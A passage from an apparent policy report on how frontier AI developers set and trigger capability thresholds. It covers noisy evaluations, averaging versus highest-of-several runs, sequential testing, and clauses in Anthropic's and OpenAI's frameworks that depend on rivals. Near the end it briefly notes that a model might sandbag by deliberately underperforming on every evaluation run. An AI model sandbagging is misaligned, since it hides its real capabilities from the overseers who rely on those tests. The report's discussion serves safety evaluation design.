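Repeated assessments can also produce an early crossing. Suppose the true acceleration is 1.7, and each estimate has the uncertainty just described. One estimate has about a 26% chance of exceeding two. With four independent estimates, the chance that at least one exceeds two is 70%. Real assessments share much of their data, which would lower this chance.

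Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material.

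Anthropic's own position changed within days:

- **2 November:** In documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. It also acknowledged that it had failed in the past to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **9 November:** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.
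- **10 November:** Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

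Acting on expectations has an advantage because a faster trend in test scores appears only after developers have finished the research that caused it. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it, and that METR's list of redacted material included forecasts for future models.

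At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It also plans to keep detailed logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. But it doesn't promise to stop developing AI. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Clauses that depend on other developers

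Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

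Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
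| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good overall |

If neither condition holds, these clauses don't require Anthropic to delay, though it writes that it would strongly consider doing so. Both conditions require strong evidence about competitors, which may be hard to get because developers keep much of their work private.

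A competitor's lucky score could weaken the first commitment by making its model appear to have caught up. Anthropic may then no longer believe it has a significant lead, even if the competitor's true capability is well behind. The near tie between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index would make a significant lead harder to demonstrate, although it doesn't show that both companies can automate research equally well.

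*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements, potentially lowering them, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

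OpenAI's clause applies if even one developer releases such a system, so it is more likely to apply as the number of developers grows. False alarms also become more likely as OpenAI judges more rival models from noisy evidence. OpenAI's promise to confirm the change first could prevent false alarms if it retests the rival's model instead of relying on the score that raised the concern.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition concerns other developers' safety practices rather than their models' capabilities, so a lucky test score would not directly affect it.

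## Should a safety trigger respond to the highest result?

A safety trigger usually should not respond to the highest of several results, because every extra run then makes it more sensitive, whether or not the developer intended that. A developer that wants an early warning can get one with fewer false alarms by averaging its runs and setting the trigger below the capability threshold.

How far below depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A false alarm leads a developer to add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, while a miss leaves a dangerous model without them.

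### When is it worth acting?

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the model has passed the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability that the model has passed the threshold is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the developer should act when that probability reaches 10%.

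The next table converts these probabilities into test scores. It assumes that the noise is two points and that every capability level near the threshold seemed equally likely before the test.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Lowest score that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | At the threshold |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 2.6 points below |
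| 99 times as much | 1% | 4.7 points below |

With a ratio of nine to one, a score two points below the threshold should trigger safeguards, even though there is an 84% chance that the model hasn't reached the threshold. An early trigger can therefore be right even if it often proves unnecessary.

The rule only works if p is a fair estimate. The highest of many scores makes p look too large, so the developer should correct the score, for example by shrinkage, before applying the rule. Otherwise the rule accounts for the danger of a miss twice, once in the weight it gives to a miss and again in the inflated score.

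### One run, any run or the average?

Suppose a developer tests a model five times, with independent errors. It could act if one particular run reaches the line, if any of the five does, or if their mean does. The table gives each rule's chance of triggering action on a model whose true capability is one standard deviation of noise below the line, and on a model the same distance above it.

| Rule | Model below the line (false alarm) | Model above the line (detection) |
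|---|---|---|
| One run | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five runs | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Mean of five runs | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The any-of-five rule catches slightly more of the dangerous models than the mean does, but it produces about 45 times as many false alarms. A model 1.1 standard deviations below the line has an even chance of triggering it. With ten runs, that distance grows to 1.5 standard deviations. In effect, the rule includes a safety margin, but the number of runs determines its size.

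The developer could choose the margin directly. If it averaged five runs and lowered the line by 0.66 standard deviations, it would detect as many dangerous models as the any-of-five rule, with a false alarm rate of 23% instead of 58%.

Averaging helps less when the runs share errors. If any two runs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean gives a false alarm 10% of the time and detects 90% of the dangerous models. The any-of-five rule gives a false alarm 41% of the time and detects 98.5%. If the mean's threshold were lowered until it also detected 98.5%, it would give a false alarm 34% of the time, so its advantage over the any-of-five rule is much smaller than when errors are independent.

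Five runs on the same questions have the same item sampling error. If that is the main source of noise, the three rules will behave almost identically.

### Many tests, checkpoints and developers

A developer that runs many tests will probably get a false alarm on at least one, even if each test is reliable. The table assumes that all the models are safe and that the tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

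| What the tests cover | Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One test of one model | 1 | 5% |
| Ten tests of one model | 10 | 40% |
| Ten tests of four checkpoints | 40 | 87% |
| The same at five developers | 200 | over 99.9% |

The developers could bring the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5% by lowering each test's false alarm rate to 0.025%. But each test would then detect only 32% of models that are truly three standard deviations above the safe level, compared with 91% at a 5% false alarm rate.

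A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this to automated searches for unwanted behaviour in AI models. At a rate of 10%, investigators who received 20 alarms would expect about two to be false. This works well for deciding which alarms to investigate, but it doesn't limit the chance of missing a dangerous capability.

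Testing too often can also make evaluations less thorough. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a three-month testing schedule had forced staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. In 2024, Anthropic moved to a six-month schedule, with an earlier assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold.

### Alert first, then confirm

A two-stage rule starts with a cheap, sensitive test. If the test flags a model, the developer gathers better evidence before taking its most expensive safety measures. That evidence could come from a retest on new questions, or from a study in which experts measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

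Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 50 are one standard deviation above the line and 950 are one below it.

| Rule | Total runs | False alarms | Dangerous models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,000 | 151 | 42 |
| Any of five runs | 5,000 | 550 | 50 |
| Mean of five runs | 5,000 | 12 | 49 |
| One run with the line lowered by one standard deviation, then the mean of five new runs at the original line | about 3,600 | 6 | 48 |

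The two-stage rule produces half as many false alarms as the five-run mean and uses about 28% fewer runs, while missing only one additional dangerous model. The saving would be larger if the second stage were a months-long laboratory study. But the retest must use new questions, or many of the models that passed by luck would pass again.

OpenAI uses a version of this approach. It first runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The company's Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or laboratory studies. If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may stop there, so these tests need to be sensitive enough to catch dangerous models.

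In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. Reaching that level instead became a first-stage alert, after which Anthropic would do more evaluation and prepare those safeguards faster.

A developer can act before the second stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new safeguards that the company introduced in August 2026, partly in response to its preliminary findings about Astra. After the alert, a developer can take measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse, and wait for confirmation before halting development for a long time.

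### How large should the safety margin be?

A safety margin has to cover progress between tests as well as noise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers setting a margin in effective compute or months, then choosing test results that would show a model is still that far from the threshold. It notes that thresholds can be abstract, that developers can't run evaluations constantly, and that cost or ethics may rule out testing a dangerous task from start to finish.

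Suppose capability rises by one point a month, the developer tests every four months, and safeguards take two months to build. In the worst case, capability is just below the trigger at one test and rises six points before new safeguards are ready. If noise is two points and the developer accepts a 10% chance of missing the last useful warning, it needs another 2.6 points of margin, so it should set the trigger 8.6 points below the threshold.

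Averaging five independent runs reduces the margin to 7.1 points. Testing every two months reduces it to 6.6, and doing both reduces it to 5.1. If capability rose twice as fast, the margin without either change would have to grow to 14.6 points.

Using the highest of five results can't replace this calculation, because it adds the equivalent of about 2.3 points regardless of how fast capability is rising or how long safeguards take to build.

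### Testing until the evidence is clear

Testers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the results seem conclusive. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that this makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. A tester who checks after every result and can continue indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

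Their solution treats testing as a series of bets against the claim that a model is safe. Suppose "safe" means that the model succeeds on at most 20% of dangerous tasks, and the tester wants to detect a 50% success rate. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each task:

- After a success, multiply the stake by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.
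- Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

Four successes in a row raise the alarm, as do five successes and three failures. If the model is safe, these bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds no matter when the tester stops. If the true success rate is 50%, the alarm goes off after about 15 tasks on average.

Zhou and colleagues developed the method to find types of input on which an AI system performs badly, and in some experiments they reached firm conclusions after only 20 observations. They warn that passing an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor could have found a weakness if there were one. Similarly, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence if the testers are poor at bringing out a model's abilities.

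*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to stop testing a model and release it. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops when it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a standard bound that allows only one check.

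This guarantee limits how often new failures occur but not how serious they are. It also holds only if the test tasks resemble real use, or if the developer knows how they differ and can correct for it.

Developers can also limit the total error rate across a whole series of models. For example, they can keep the total from exceeding 5%, however many models they test, by allowing the nth model an error rate of 5%/(n(n + 1)). The first model gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

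The trigger rule depends on which error the budget covers. If it covers false alarms and noise is two points, the first model must score 3.9 points above the threshold to trigger safeguards, and the tenth must score 6.6 points above it. Later models would be harder to flag, even though they are probably more dangerous. If the budget covers misses, the developer must act unless the first model scores at least 3.9 points below the threshold and the tenth at least 6.6 points below.

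*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses the second kind of budget. It limits the probability of ever deploying a version whose error rate is too high, however many updates developers propose. The method relies on simulated data with known answers, and nothing equivalent exists for most dangerous capabilities.

### A model of missed and late warnings

Developers can also miss a crossing because they have too few suitable tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place tests on a scale of danger and estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, the chance that they have noticed a crossing is:

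1 − e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

The estimate is below the true danger by about 1/k on average. In the examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is usually 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The stronger set of tests starts with four times the detection rate of the weaker one. The delays in the table are averages for the crossings that the tests detect.

| Situation | Stronger tests: chance of a miss | Stronger tests: delay (steps) | Weaker tests: chance of a miss | Weaker tests: delay (steps) |
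|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good tests at every level | almost none | 0.5 | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Few effective tests above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Threshold set where there are few effective tests | over 80% | about 1 | over 80% | about 1 |

The weaker tests have a shorter delay in the second row only because they miss more of the crossings they would have detected late. In the third row, good tests at lower levels don't help. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near current capabilities and tests for more severe dangers. Developers may not see models approaching the threshold if they test only near it, and they may fall further behind as models improve if they test only current capabilities.

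In this model, the highest result is never too high, because Bova and colleagues assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. They acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice. If a system had a 2% chance of accidentally passing each of 20 tests above its true level, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the estimate was too high. Their estimate never falls as systems advance, so a false positive would stay in the record, as a lucky score does on a frontier chart.

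The model therefore strongly supports using sensitive tests when the danger is high, but it can't show that developers should act on a single positive result without checking it.

### Tying capability thresholds to risk

The cost rule requires an estimate of how much harm a miss would cause. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that developers first decide what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable. Developers should then work out how a capability could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become unacceptable without more safeguards.

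Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds could make them more consistent across different dangers and make it harder for a company to see a result first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But there is little data on past AI disasters, and companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without strictly determining them, and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

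Errors in the risk estimate can matter more than noise in a test. Suppose a developer estimates that risk rises tenfold with every five points of capability. If it underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, it will set its threshold five points too high, and averaging more test runs won't correct the error.

The cost of false alarms is also uncertain. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. At that rate, a developer spending $1 billion a month on the affected computing would pay an extra $600 million for three months of unnecessary monitoring.

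Suppose a miss would create a 5% chance of $200 billion in damage, for an expected cost of $10 billion. The developer should act if the probability of a crossing exceeds 6%. If the chance of that damage were only 0.1%, the developer should act only if the probability of a crossing exceeded 75%. Two developers could therefore agree about a model's score and the cost of safeguards but disagree about whether to act.

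Regulators in other industries are often especially cautious about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear industry requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. They suggest larger safety margins where harm would be more severe or harder to reverse.

### Early action and false alarms

The main advantage of an early trigger is that it leaves more time to build safeguards. These can take months, and a model may already be in use inside the company before outsiders see it. Early triggers also guard against weak elicitation. The highest result deserves more weight when errors mostly lower scores and accidental success is rare.

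Even then, repeated runs may not fix the problem, because a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on every run. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation methods that overcome this, or for a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. A stated margin can also allow for sandbagging, whereas the highest of five results may be too low if the model underperformed in all five.

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore real ones. In the example with 1,000 models, only 8% of the any-of-five rule's alarms are real, compared with 80% for the mean. One of the barriers to effective testing that Bova and colleagues list is the dismissal of early warnings as false positives, which is easier to justify when most alarms are false.

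False alarms can also create pressure to change the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after the Astra alert, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reported that Anthropic might rewrite its policy as it neared its own research threshold.

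A revision can correct a badly placed threshold, so these cases don't show that either company wanted weaker rules. But a company has more reason to loosen a threshold if crossing it automatically triggers a very expensive response. A two-stage rule reduces that incentive because the first alert costs less.

### When a rival's crossing permits weaker safeguards

An early trigger is cautious only if it leads to stronger safeguards. As described in the previous section, some company policies allow weaker safeguards, or end a commitment to delay, when a rival has reached a similar capability. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's version of this clause. Under such a clause, a result that wrongly shows a rival has crossed the threshold reduces safety, because the developer relaxes its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

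Suppose six rivals each have a model one standard deviation below the line. If the developer judges each model by a single run, there is a 65% chance that at least one will appear to have crossed it. With the any-of-five rule the chance is over 99%, and with the mean of five runs it is 7%.

Weighing the harm of each error also gives a different answer for a rival's model, because the cautious choice is to leave safeguards in place. If relaxing them by mistake is nine times as harmful as keeping them unnecessarily, the developer should relax them only when it is more than 90% sure that the rival has crossed the threshold. With noise of two points, the rival must score at least 2.6 points above the threshold. For its own model, the developer should strengthen safeguards once the score reaches 2.6 points below the threshold.

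A rival model's score exactly at the threshold is therefore too weak a reason for a developer to relax its safeguards, though the same score from its own model would be more than enough reason to strengthen them.

Some safeguards don't depend on rivals. According to GovAI, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do, so a rival's lucky score can't weaken that commitment.
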